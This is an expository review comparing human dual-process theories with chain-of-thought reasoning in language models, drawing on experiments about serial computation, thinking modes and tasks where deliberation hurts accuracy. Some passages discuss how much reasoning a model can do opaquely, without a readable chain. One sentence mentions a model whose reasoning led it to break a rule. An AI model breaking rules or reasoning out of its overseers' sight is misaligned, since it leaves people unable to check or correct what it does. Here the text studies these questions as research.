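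De Neys presents the model as a work in progress. There is little direct evidence that practice turns deliberate answers into intuitive ones in the way the model requires. The model's simple calculation also treats two weak intuitions as conflicting just as much as two strong ones, which De Neys thinks is probably an oversimplification.

Sherman and Klein have more basic objections. They cite behavioural and brain research suggesting that noticing a conflict takes attention and effort, which would make it a System 2 task and bring back the circle. De Neys could answer that practice has produced an effortless version of the skill. But they ask how anyone could show that the model is wrong if someone can always propose an effortless process that nobody has measured. That question is fair, and it closely resembles De Neys's complaint about exclusivity.

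Sherman and Klein also doubt that fast thinking always comes first. In research by Payne, people had to judge whether an object was a gun or a tool, and they relied on racial stereotypes only when they couldn't tell which it was. On this interpretation, controlled processing had priority and the automatic association was the fallback, the reverse of the default-interventionist order. Sherman and Klein would prefer psychologists to identify what each process does and test when it takes effort or intention, without sorting the processes into two systems.

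### One process or two?

A theory with only one system would still have the switch problem. De Neys points out that a person with one process that can run at different intensities still has to decide when to put in more effort. The question is whether deliberation involves a different kind of processing or more of the same kind.

Evans and Stanovich cite evidence from belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In experiments by Evans, Barston and Pollard, participants judged whether conclusions followed from premises. One argument ran: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises show only that some cigarettes are not addictive. Even so, 71% of participants accepted it. Across the four kinds of argument, both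 logic and belief affected the acceptance rate:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer see a conflict between two rules here, which doesn't require two kinds of processing. Evans and Stanovich accept that a conflict alone doesn't show that there are two kinds, but add that people reason less logically and rely more on belief when they have little time or have to remember something else. They argue that if these restrictions merely made the task harder, people would guess more, which would weaken the influence of belief as well as logic.

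This is good evidence against the idea that people under pressure simply make more random mistakes. It is weaker evidence against Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's single-process theory, in which people short of time or attention fall back on rules that are easy to apply. Checking whether a conclusion sounds true is presumably easier than checking whether it follows from the premises, so their theory would predict much the same result.

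One of their own arguments is weak, though. They claim that intuition and deliberation are alike because both follow rules, and point out that even the visual system seems to follow a rule when it makes a dot shaded at the top look hollow and a dot shaded at the bottom look raised. Evans and Stanovich reply that any process a computer can model follows rules in some sense, so the shared rule-following can't settle whether two different mechanisms are involved.

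Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, see little reason to keep the distinction between intuition and deliberation. They would treat reasoning as weighing several cues, a process that existing models of decision-making already describe in detail. One advantage of these models is that they make numerical predictions that researchers can compare with people's behavior.

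*Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (Forst and Glöckner, 2026) reports a test of this kind with 128 people. Each person made 60 choices between two imaginary stocks. For each choice, a table showed which of four experts expected each stock to do well, and how often each expert had been right before, for example 80 times out of 100. The researchers told one group to decide intuitively, spontaneously and as quickly as possible, and the other to decide consciously and reflectively and to take their time.

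Forst and Glöckner then tested which of several models best matched each person's choices, decision times and confidence. Their main candidate was a network in which each expert and each stock has a level of activation. A favourable prediction raises a stock's activation and an unfavourable one lowers it, with more weight for more reliable experts. The two stocks also lower each other's activation, and activation flows back from the stocks to the experts. The network updates until the activations stop changing, and the stock with the higher activation is the predicted choice. The number of updates predicts how long the person takes, and the final difference between the stocks' activations predicts how confident the person is.

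The alternatives were step-by-step rules: adding up the experts' predictions weighted by reliability, counting all the experts equally, or following the most reliable expert whose predictions differ between the stocks. If deliberation brings in a different, rule-based kind of processing, these rules should describe the choices of more people in the group that deliberated.

| | Told to decide intuitively (67 people) | Told to deliberate (61 people) |
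|---|---|---|
| Average decision time | 5.6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| Choices matching the rational solution | 87% | 91% |
| People best described by the network | 63% | 54% |
| People best described by weighted adding | 24% | 33% |
| People best described by a simpler rule | 13% | 13% |

The rational solution here combines the experts' track records according to probability theory, assuming that the experts make their predictions independently. The network best described 59% of participants overall and was the most common best description in both groups. Weighted adding best described a larger share of the group that deliberated, as a two-process theorist would expect, but the overall difference between the groups could easily have arisen by chance. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized shift reliably, but it could have missed a smaller one.

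Decision times give more reason to favour the network. Every problem had four experts, so adding up their predictions should always take the same number of steps. But people took longer when the evidence pointed in different directions, as the network predicts. The network's predictions of decision times and confidence were also more closely related to people's actual times and confidence in the group told to deliberate. If deliberation had replaced this process with step-by-step calculation, they should have been less closely related in that group.

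Forst and Glöckner warn against concluding that intuition and deliberation are always the same process. Another model they didn't test might fit as well or better, and other tasks might bring in other kinds of processing. Participants had all the information in front of them and spent about nine seconds on a choice even when they deliberated. Working out the square root of 19,163, by contrast, requires a learned procedure and memory for intermediate results. The experiment gives little reason to think that a single process of this kind could do that too.

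Even so, deliberation reduced the share of choices that departed from the rational solution from 13% to 9%, without any clear change in the process behind those choices. Forst and Glöckner suggest that deliberation may help people double-check their understanding of a problem, or may adjust the settings of the same process. One setting in their model controls how much more weight a person gives to reliable experts than to unreliable ones. It averaged 1.70 in the intuitive group and 1.97 in the deliberate group, and earlier simulations had found that a value of about 2 brings the model closest to the rational solution. The difference wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, so the explanation based on adjusted settings is tentative.

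A cashier who counts the money in a till twice uses the same method both times, and the second count can still catch a mistake in the first. Deliberation can likewise help without a second system, so the fact that it helps is not evidence that a second system exists. If an AI model refuses more harmful requests after writing a chain of thought, the improvement may be real and worth having, but it doesn't show that the model has switched to a different kind of processing. Giving up the two-systems theory also gives a developer no reason to expect deliberation to stop working.

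## Is a chain of thought a second system inside a model?

Psychologists have to infer from people's behaviour whether the mind uses one kind of processing or two, but engineers can look inside a language model and see a single network. The same network, with the same weights, produces every token of both the chain of thought and the answer, so no second system switches on when a model starts to "think". The chain of thought still matters because it lets the model carry out calculations that are too long for one pass through the network.

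### One network writes every token

A reasoning model typically ends its chain of thought with a special marker and then produces its answer. The marker is another token in the text, and the same network generates the tokens before and after it.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word, so they have to write down anything they will need later. The model likewise depends on the text to carry information from one pass to the next. Most systems do store some internal results to save time, but the network could recompute all of them from the text.

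Chains and answers differ in some ways. Developers train the answer to suit a reader, whereas some training methods reward only a correct answer and let the chain take any form that helps produce it. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that a measure of models' confidence in each token was 3% to 20% higher in their answers than in their chains. The paper interprets the chain as a search and the answer as a decision, which may be a fair description of the output. But one set of weights can produce both hesitant and confident text, so the difference in confidence isn't evidence of a second mechanism.

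A developer can add a second system, of course, such as Herd's independent reviewer, but a chain of thought doesn't create one.

### What writing things down adds

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, but it needs the output of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps one pass can perform in sequence, however long the prompt is.

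Suppose five cups stand in a row with a coin under the cup in position 1. Someone then swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, 2 and 5, 1 and 2, 2 and 4, and finally 1 and 4. Where is the coin? Imagine a model that can follow only two swaps in one pass:

1. The first pass follows the coin from 1 to 3 to 5, and writes "5".
2. The second pass reads "5", follows the coin to 2 and then 1, and writes "1".
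3. The third pass reads "1", finds that the next swap leaves the coin alone and the last one moves it to 4, and answers "4".

Without the written numbers, this model would lose track of the coin after two swaps and have to guess.

A real network can take a shortcut by combining swaps in parallel. One part of a layer can work out the combined effect of the first two swaps while other parts combine the third with the fourth and the fifth with the sixth. The next layer can then combine those results. Each round doubles the number of swaps covered, but the network has a limited number of layers, so it should still fail on a long enough list.

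Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's abilities depend on the number of intermediate steps it may write for an input of length *n*.

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of circuits of fixed depth |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
| About *n* | Also any problem that needs only a fixed number of possible states, such as following the coin |
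| Any polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log *n* is about 10, so a ten-token chain should add little on problems of this kind, while a thousand-token chain could add a lot.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result, and the proof shows how the chain helps. Any computation of this kind can be broken into logic gates, each of which combines one or two earlier values. At each step of the chain, the transformer retrieves the values for one gate, computes it and writes down the result. With *T* steps it can carry out any computation that needs *T* gates, even if each gate depends on the result of the one before. Li and colleagues also trained transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects,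 a task much like the cups. Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, which is what guessing among five positions would give.

The limits on transformers without a chain of thought depend on widely believed conjectures in complexity theory. The positive results concern somewhat idealised transformers, and they show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the limit in small transformers that had to track a sequence of rearrangements with 60 possible outcomes. Without a chain, two-layer models could track about 8 steps, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. With a chain that recorded every intermediate result, four-layer models solved every length tested, up to 128 steps. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, which gives the network more text to process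 but no intermediate results to build on, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, no better than guessing.

Larger models need the chain too, though it doesn't guarantee success. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, a similar puzzle about rotating an object. With its full chain, the model solved 62% of puzzles with four rotations and 29% of those with eight. Without the chain, it never solved more than 3%.

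A model can still do a lot of computation in one pass. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated an upper bound on how many basic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, a model can perform in sequence before it has to write a token. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,662. So a model that answers without a chain of thought may have done some reasoning that nobody can read.

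Different designs could allow much more of this hidden work. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that a similar measure has grown slowly in open models over recent years. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But a model that passed its internal state from one step to the next without turning it into words could reason at length without a readable chain. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that refines a whole passage over several rounds. If people can understand the information passed between rounds, the model's hidden depth is at most 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model. If they can't, it could be 28.6 times.

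These results suggest that a chain of thought should improve safety most when a decision depends on many steps that build on one another. An agent might need such steps to notice that a dozen innocent-looking purchases add up to a weapon, but probably not to recognise a plain request for bomb-making instructions. He and colleagues discuss Jev, a product sold as a "System One" model because it decides in one pass. Its intended uses include guardrails, which screen for unsafe requests or output. He and colleagues expect one pass to be enough for such tasks, although they didn't test this. If they are right, and a chain of thought still makes a model refuse plainly harmful requests more often, the extra serial computation is probably not the reason.

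### The case for calling it deliberation

The chain of thought arguably resembles working memory, which Evans and Stanovich use to define reflective thinking. The model writes "5" and uses it in the next step, much as a person following the cups would keep the coin's position in mind. But Levy and colleagues point out that a person's notes supplement an internal memory, while the text is all that a model carries from one pass to the next. A model also needs text to answer directly, since it has to read the question. So using memory doesn't distinguish "thinking" from direct answering in a model, although it is supposed to distinguish reflection from intuition in people. The chain of thought resembles working memory only in that it stores intermediate results for the model to build on.

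Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, reverse the analogy by treating human deliberation as a long chain of thought. They model a person as having something like a language model in the brain, which takes in the situation and relevant memories and produces whatever a person like that would do next. In their model, the same network produces both snap judgments, which are short or immediate completions, and deliberation, which is a long one. They write that deliberation is "not the action of a separate 'system 2'" but a learned habit.

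On this theory, the bat-and-ball problem brings to mind both "10 cents" and the beginning of an equation. As in De Neys's model, the conflict creates uncertainty, which someone with the right habit will resolve by working through the equations. Remembering a string of digits interferes with this because the digits keep interrupting the chain, but a completion as short as "10 cents" can still be produced. The theory can therefore explain why memory tasks impair reflection more than intuition, a difference that Evans and Stanovich count as evidence for two kinds of processing.

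It can also explain why deliberation sometimes makes people more biased. Leibo and colleagues imagine a supporter of gun control looking at figures that seem, at first glance, to show that a gun ban reduced crime. The supporter does the proper calculation, gets the opposite result, and keeps reasoning until they find an excuse to dismiss it. Each step is part of the context for the next, so an early commitment can steer the whole chain.

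The theory makes the analogy more plausible by dropping the idea of a second system. But it is weak evidence that people and models deliberate in the same way, because it assumes that people work like language models. Leibo and colleagues cite research in which language models predicted activity in the brain's language areas, but those experiments tested how people understand language, not how they deliberate.

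Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that reasoning models really do reason, even though their reasoning began as imitation. A model that imitates thinking aloud can try out a line of thought, find a mistake and revise it. Unlike a parrot, it gains information from its own words. They regard this as only part of what people do when they reason, and as brittle, because models lack common sense and direct experience of the world. The coin puzzle supports their main point, since the written "5" affects the model's answer. But a single system can reason, so their argument doesn't support the idea of a second one.

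Other researchers think language models lack System 2. Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, compares them to human intuition and instinct, and argues that explicit thinking with symbols requires something more. Sun's version of dual-process theory separates the two kinds of processing partly by how they represent information, not by speed, so a longer chain of thought from the same network wouldn't be enough. Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, likewise treats neural networks as System 1 and symbolic programs as System 2, and argues that intelligence needs both.

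They may be right about how human minds are organised, but their case that models need a separate symbolic component looks weak. Sun cites a 2023 assessment of GPT-4, which predates reasoning models. The small transformers in He and colleagues' study had no symbolic component, yet with a chain of thought they applied an exact rule through 128 steps with full accuracy.

### Models that reason when told not to

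If a chain of thought isn't a separate system, switching it off may not stop the reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with their thinking modes turned off or, in one case, set to the minimum. One question asked for the area of a rectangle twice as long as it was wide, with a diagonal of 5√5. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B wrote its chain of thought in its ordinary answer instead, reasoning that *w*² + (2*w*)² = 125, so *w* = 5 and the area is 10 × 5 = 50.

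A second model, GPT-5.5, judged whether each response contained a visible step of reasoning, and on a sample of 600 responses it agreed with human judges 98.8% of the time. The share of responses that contained such a step depended heavily on the type of question:

| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, plus an instruction not to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
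| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62% |

The open-ended questions were mathematics problems, so their subject matter could have explained some of this, but the pattern held when Lei and colleagues rewrote one set of multiple-choice questions in the other two forms. Reasoning appeared in 87% of Qwen3-32B's responses to the original questions, 37% when the task was only to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, and 90% when the task was to produce the answer.

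Instructing the models not to reason lowered their accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 percentage points on average. When the researchers forced four of the models to begin with "The answer is", accuracy fell from 84% to 33%. This fits the limits on serial computation, because a model that must answer at once can't write down intermediate results first. But the forced opening also produced some oddly formatted responses, so it may have disrupted the models in other ways.

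Many experiments on deliberation compare a model with its thinking mode on and off. If the model reasons in both conditions, the comparison will tend to underestimate the effect of reasoning. Suppose reasoning reduces how often a model complies with harmful requests from 20% to 10%, but the model also reasons in 60% of its responses when thinking is off. Its compliance rate with thinking off will be 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 14%, so the measured improvement will be 4 percentage points instead of 10. These figures are invented, and Lei and colleagues didn't test harmful requests, but a model with thinking off could easily begin its reply by considering why someone might want the information.

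Psychologists have much the same problem, because people answering under a deadline may still deliberate to some extent. AI researchers can at least read the output and separate responses that contain reasoning from those that don't. But the output doesn't show how much work the network did within each pass, and the responses without reasoning may mostly be answers to easier questions.

### How well do the features match?

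| Typical or defining feature of human deliberation | Does a chain of thought share it? |
|---|---|
| Slow | Yes |
| Works in serial steps | Yes |
| Uses working memory | Partly: it stores intermediate results, but direct answers also depend on the text |
| Effortful | Only in using more computation |
| Not autonomous | Not clearly |
| Conscious | Nothing in the text establishes this |
| Can override a default | It can influence the answer but can't veto it |

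The match in speed is weak evidence for a second system, because Evans and Stanovich regard slowness as typical of reflection but not essential to it. Serial steps are a better match, and the formal results explain why they matter. But Leibo and colleagues note that practice can make a long sequence of steps automatic, so even serial thinking in people isn't always deliberate.

The effort of human deliberation has no close parallel in a chain of thought. People find hard thinking unpleasant and often avoid it, whereas a model uses about as much computation for a token in its chain of thought as for a token in its answer. The added time and expense fall on the user.

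A chain of thought seems autonomous in much the way intuition is, since the prompt starts it and each token follows from the text so far. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, models often kept reasoning after being told to stop, which looks more like habit than controlled deliberation.

People can read a chain of thought, but that doesn't mean the model is aware of it. The text also doesn't have to show all the work. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs the earlier numbers to compute 42, but the list doesn't show the sum that combines them, 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A chain of thought can also record useful results without explaining how the model reached them, so its faithfulness needs separate testing.

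In the default-interventionist model, slow thinking can override fast thinking, and this power matters most for safety. A chain of thought only influences the answer, alongside everything the network learned in training. Leibo and colleagues expect norms absorbed through long practice to prevail over norms stated in words, and they compare this to the finding that training changes a model's behaviour more reliably than prompting.

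On mathematics problems, the chain usually settles the answer. When He and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B's chains on a set of competition problems to their first half, the model got 33% of the problems right, close to the 38% for which that half already contained the answer. Shuffling a chain's sentences made almost no difference, presumably because the model could still find the one containing the answer. A chain about whether to break a rule may settle the matter just as firmly but in the wrong direction, as in Bandara and colleagues' two failures, where the same network proposed the plan and wrote the reasons for and against it.

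## When does thinking longer make people or models less accurate?

Psychologists have found tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate. If human and machine deliberation work in the same way, a chain of thought should make models less accurate on those tasks too. Sometimes it does, but the human and model results match only loosely. Models also lose accuracy on problems where careful thought presumably helps people, and some of the human findings are less certain than they first seemed.

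### Tasks on which thinking hurts people

In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Half then wrote a description of the robber, while the others did an unrelated writing task. When both groups tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs, those who had written a description were about 25 percentage points less likely to succeed. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

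Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories. Participants wrote the description straight after the video, then did a crossword for 20 minutes before seeing the photographs. Describing the robber lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 7). But the protocol had accidentally reversed the original order of the tasks. When 22 of the laboratories put the crossword first and the description just before the photographs, correct identifications fell by 16 points (12 to 20), and every laboratory found a drop.

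So the effect is real, but its size depends heavily on timing and its cause is less clear. Participants could also answer that the robber wasn't in the line-up. Among those who got it wrong, people who had written a description were more likely to give this answer and less likely to pick an innocent person. Writing the description may have distorted their memory, or it may just have made them reluctant to pick anyone. Because every line-up included the robber, reluctance could only lower their scores, whereas in a line-up without the robber it would have prevented false accusations. The experiment therefore can't show whether writing a description made people more cautious or worse at recognizing the robber. Studies of AI models that report only harmful compliance have the same problem.

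Thinking about reasons may also distort preferences. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. The researchers thought introspection drew attention to noticeable but irrelevant features, according to *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, JoVE's teaching summary of the study. For example, a student looking for reasons might mention how easily a jam spreads because that is easier to put into words than its taste.

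The jam experiment had forty-nine participants, too few for a precise estimate. Halberstadt and Levine reported a similar loss of agreement with experts in 1999, which supports the general idea but doesn't repeat the experiment. Agreement with experts is also a debatable measure of accuracy, since a student who likes a jam that experts dislike hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

The third case is implicit learning, in which people pick up a pattern that they can't state. Suppose every valid string of letters starts with T, continues with any number of Ps and ends in either S or VX. TPPS and TPVX are valid, but TPSP isn't. Experiments use more complicated rules than this one, and participants see examples of valid strings but not the rules. They can often tell new valid strings from invalid ones without being able to explain how. Reber reported in 1976 that telling people to look for the rules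 made them worse at telling the strings apart. However, *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) notes that some studies find this harm and others don't.

### The same tasks for language models

Liu and colleagues used findings from psychology to look for tasks on which a chain of thought makes models perform worse. They expected this on tasks where thinking hurts people's performance and whatever limits people also limits models. They chose six tasks that met the first condition and judged that three also met the second. The table shows results for GPT-4o, one of the leading models at the time, and lists those three tasks first.

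| Task | GPT-4o answering directly | GPT-4o with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string fits a hidden pattern | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
| Find the same person among five faces | 64% correct | 51% correct |
| Learn labels for ten vehicles, with exceptions to the obvious rule | 2.9 rounds needed | 12.5 rounds needed |
| Spot a contradiction between two statements | 53% correct | 94% correct |
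| Judge water levels in tilted cups | 38% correct | 40% correct |
| Choose the best of four apartments, when one is clearly best | 80% correct | 87% correct |

Other models also showed the first three results. On the hidden patterns, seven of the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested with and without a chain of thought did worse with it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. All six models that could handle the face task did worse with a chain of thought, although one drop was small enough to be due to chance. The largest gap that Liu and colleagues report, 36 points, is weaker evidence than GPT-4o's own 23-point drop. It compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on the hidden patterns, and the two models differ in more than whether they reason before answering.

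The vehicle task shows most clearly what went wrong. One feature of the vehicles predicted the right label 80% of the time, but each vehicle also had a unique colour. The model could see its earlier guesses and the feedback on them, so it could get every label right by looking up the colour. When GPT-4o answered directly, it did so by the second or third round. With a chain of thought, it levelled off at about 8 out of 10, the score expected from following the 80% rule. Liu and colleagues think the chain of thought led the model to favour the general rule over the answers it could already see. People learn this task more slowly when they try to explain the labels, apparently because they too look for a simple rule.

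Liu and colleagues attribute the results on the other three tasks to differences between people and models. People become worse at noticing a contradiction after they try to explain how both statements could be true, but most models did little better than guessing even without a chain of thought, so their accuracy could not fall much. People judge the tilted cups better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words, but a model probably has no sense of movement to draw on. In the apartment study, people had to remember 48 statements that each appeared for one second, whereas a model can reread them all.

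This explanation does not fully account for some results. On the contradictions, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus lost 4 to 8 points on the two larger sets of questions. In 2024, Liu and colleagues wrote that the chain of thought did no harm on these three tasks. In the published version, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) call the effects mixed, which fits the numbers better.

The apartment task may not belong on the list of tasks where deliberation hurts people. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious* reports several experiments that failed to find that people choose better when distracted from deliberating. If deliberation doesn't hurt people on this task, the models' improvement doesn't conflict with the human results.

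Predicting where thinking will hurt models also depends in large part on the second condition. A developer who knew only that thinking hurts people would have expected it to hurt models on all six tasks, but it clearly did so on three. To predict better, Liu and colleagues had to consider what words can express, what earlier text a model can access and what information it has about movement. None of these considerations requires a theory of two systems. Faces and complicated letter patterns are hard to describe, so anything that reasons in words may lose information about them. Liu and colleagues don't claim that models and people work in the same way, and they present the psychology as a tool for finding likely failures.

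Thinking longer can make people and models less accurate for different reasons, even when the results match. The people in the robbery experiment had to remember a face, while the models were given the original picture. Reluctance to choose a face might explain why the witnesses became less accurate, but it can't explain the models' drop in accuracy, because they had to choose one of the five faces.

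### Where a chain of thought helps

Chain of thought seems to help most with problems that have a definite calculation or logical structure. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues cited by Liu and colleagues, found gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic reasoning. This fits the formal results on serial computation.

A similar division appears in a later test on questions from the American law school admission exam. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared models with thinking on and off across 1,037 practice questions. Thinking didn't make Claude Opus 4 less accurate on either kind of question. It added 3.9 points in logical reasoning and 0.2 in reading comprehension, though the 0.2-point gain could easily have been chance. But the model already answered more than 95% of the questions correctly, which left little room for improvement on either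 kind.

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, tried to train models in the two styles of thinking. They collected 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive answer and a reflective one. When the question is whether a fasting diet works, the intuitive answer points to celebrities in great shape, and the reflective one is that it depends on scientific evidence and the person's health. The researchers made the two answers about equally long, at just over 80 tokens, so that a model wouldn't just learn to write longer answers. They then trained copies of the same model to prefer one kind or the other, using two training methods.

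| Llama 3 8B | Original model | Trained on intuitive answers | Trained on reflective answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction problems | 82.5% | 80.5–80.8% | 89.9–90.1% |
| Single-equation problems | 90.7% | 77.2–87.4% | 94.4–94.5% |
| Commonsense questions | 71.4% | 72.3–72.8% | 69.6–71.4% |
| Commonsense questions that need several facts | 67.6% | 67.7–68.2% | 60.9–67.4% |

The ranges show the results of the two methods. Training on reflective answers clearly helped with arithmetic. The case for intuition is weaker, because training on intuitive answers raised commonsense scores by less than 1.5 points. Reflective training lowered them by almost 7 points with one method but barely at all with the other.

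It is also doubtful that this experiment compares fast thinking with slow thinking. The "System 1" answers run to several sentences and give reasons, so the training may have taught the models to sound confident or cautious as much as to think in a particular way. Ziabari and colleagues found that the reflectively trained model used more words such as "might" and "possibly". A cautious style could lead a model to keep checking a sum, but also to hedge on everyday questions with obvious answers.

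### When more thinking becomes too much

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes an inverted U in which accuracy first rises with the length of a model's chain of thought, then falls. It cites Gema and colleagues (2025) and several other groups. But models tend to write more on harder questions, which they also get wrong more often, so longer chains would lead to more wrong answers even if the extra length did no harm. To test whether length itself lowers accuracy, researchers have to change the amount of thinking while keeping the questions the same.

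*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models with and without thinking on three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. HiToM includes questions about what one character thinks another thinks, up to four levels deep. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wider range of mental states. The cleanest comparisons come from two Qwen3 models that can run with thinking on or off, using the same weights.

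| Test | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Thinking helped both models on one test, hurt both on another, and helped one but hurt the other on the third. The averages also don't show how often thinking changed whether individual answers were correct. On the deepest HiToM questions, thinking apparently spoiled nearly as many of Qwen3-32B's answers as it corrected. The model answered 58 questions correctly in both modes, another 49 only with thinking on, and another 39 only with it off.

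Gong and colleagues then varied the amount of thinking directly. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest, while effort made little difference on the other two tests. They conclude that long deliberation makes models less accurate on complex social questions because the reasoning has few intermediate results to check.

Some of the long responses may have been wrong only because they hit the output limit before reaching an answer. Gong and colleagues limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English. The errors of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. That gain could come from preventing overthinking, from getting answers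 that would otherwise have been cut off, or from both. The new score was also about 15 points higher than the same model's score without thinking, so a moderate amount of thinking helped a great deal.

The format of the questions mattered too. DeepSeek-R1's score on HiToM rose from 54.9% to 69.1% when the multiple-choice options were removed. Gong and colleagues found that with the options present, it often searched for a way to justify one of them instead of following the story. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is more favourable to reasoning, and the evidence doesn't yet support a general rule about how reasoning affects theory of mind.

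### Do models suffer where people do?

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that if reasoning interferes with patterns a model has absorbed from statistics, it should also weaken stereotypes, which come from similar statistics in text. Apsel and Jones (2026) tested this prediction on newer models in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. In their task, a model might pair words about careers and families with either "Ben" or "Julia". A score of 1 means that every pairing follows the stereotype, and 0 means no bias either way.

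With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18, while the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Apsel and Jones then tested neutral words that usually appear alongside positive or negative ones, such as "restore" (peace, health) and "cause" (damage, chaos). If reasoning interfered with absorbed patterns in general, it should have lowered scores on these words too, but it didn't produce a similar reduction.

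The differences between stereotypes suggest another explanation. Reasoning had its largest effect on associations between race and guilt, which are widely recognised as harmful, and almost no effect on those involving skin tone, where words such as "dark" and "light" have many other uses. Perhaps reasoning helps some models detect a stereotype that their training discourages. If so, the improvement depends on what the models learned about stereotypes and has little to do with how people learn letter patterns.

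Thinking can also make models less accurate at tasks where nothing suggests it would make people less accurate. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a set of tests on handling individual letters, Qwen3.6-27B was less accurate at recognising palindromes with thinking turned on, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. People would presumably do better by checking the letters one by one.

Misleading sentences are a bigger problem for the analogy. In "The old man the boats", most people first read "man" as a noun and have to start again when the sentence makes no sense. Under the default-interventionist model, slow thinking should help in exactly this situation. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that thinking helped sufficiently large models with several kinds of difficult sentence, but often failed to help with misleading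 ones like this and sometimes made performance worse. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped models with hidden social meanings but hurt them on some trick questions, where they abandoned a correct first answer.

So the prediction holds only in a weak form. Tasks on which deliberation makes people less accurate are a sensible place to check for the same effect in models, particularly if the tasks involve something that is hard to put into words. The human results are useful for designing tests, but alone they don't reliably identify the tasks on which deliberation will make models less accurate, and they miss others. They also give little support to the idea that a chain of thought and human deliberation share a mechanism.

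### Reviewing a finished answer

Checking an answer is different from thinking longer before giving one, because the model already has a specific answer to examine. Early results were discouraging. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) cites *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) among studies suggesting that many apparent successes of reflection depend on outside help, such as a failed software test or a message saying that the answer is wrong.

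In their own experiment, they asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't closely resemble a published question. In each of 64 sessions, one model proposed four questions. The same three of the eight models graded the questions in every session, including their own. The model that wrote the questions then explained why any rejected ones had failed, wrote itself advice and tried again. For comparison, it also tried again without any advice.

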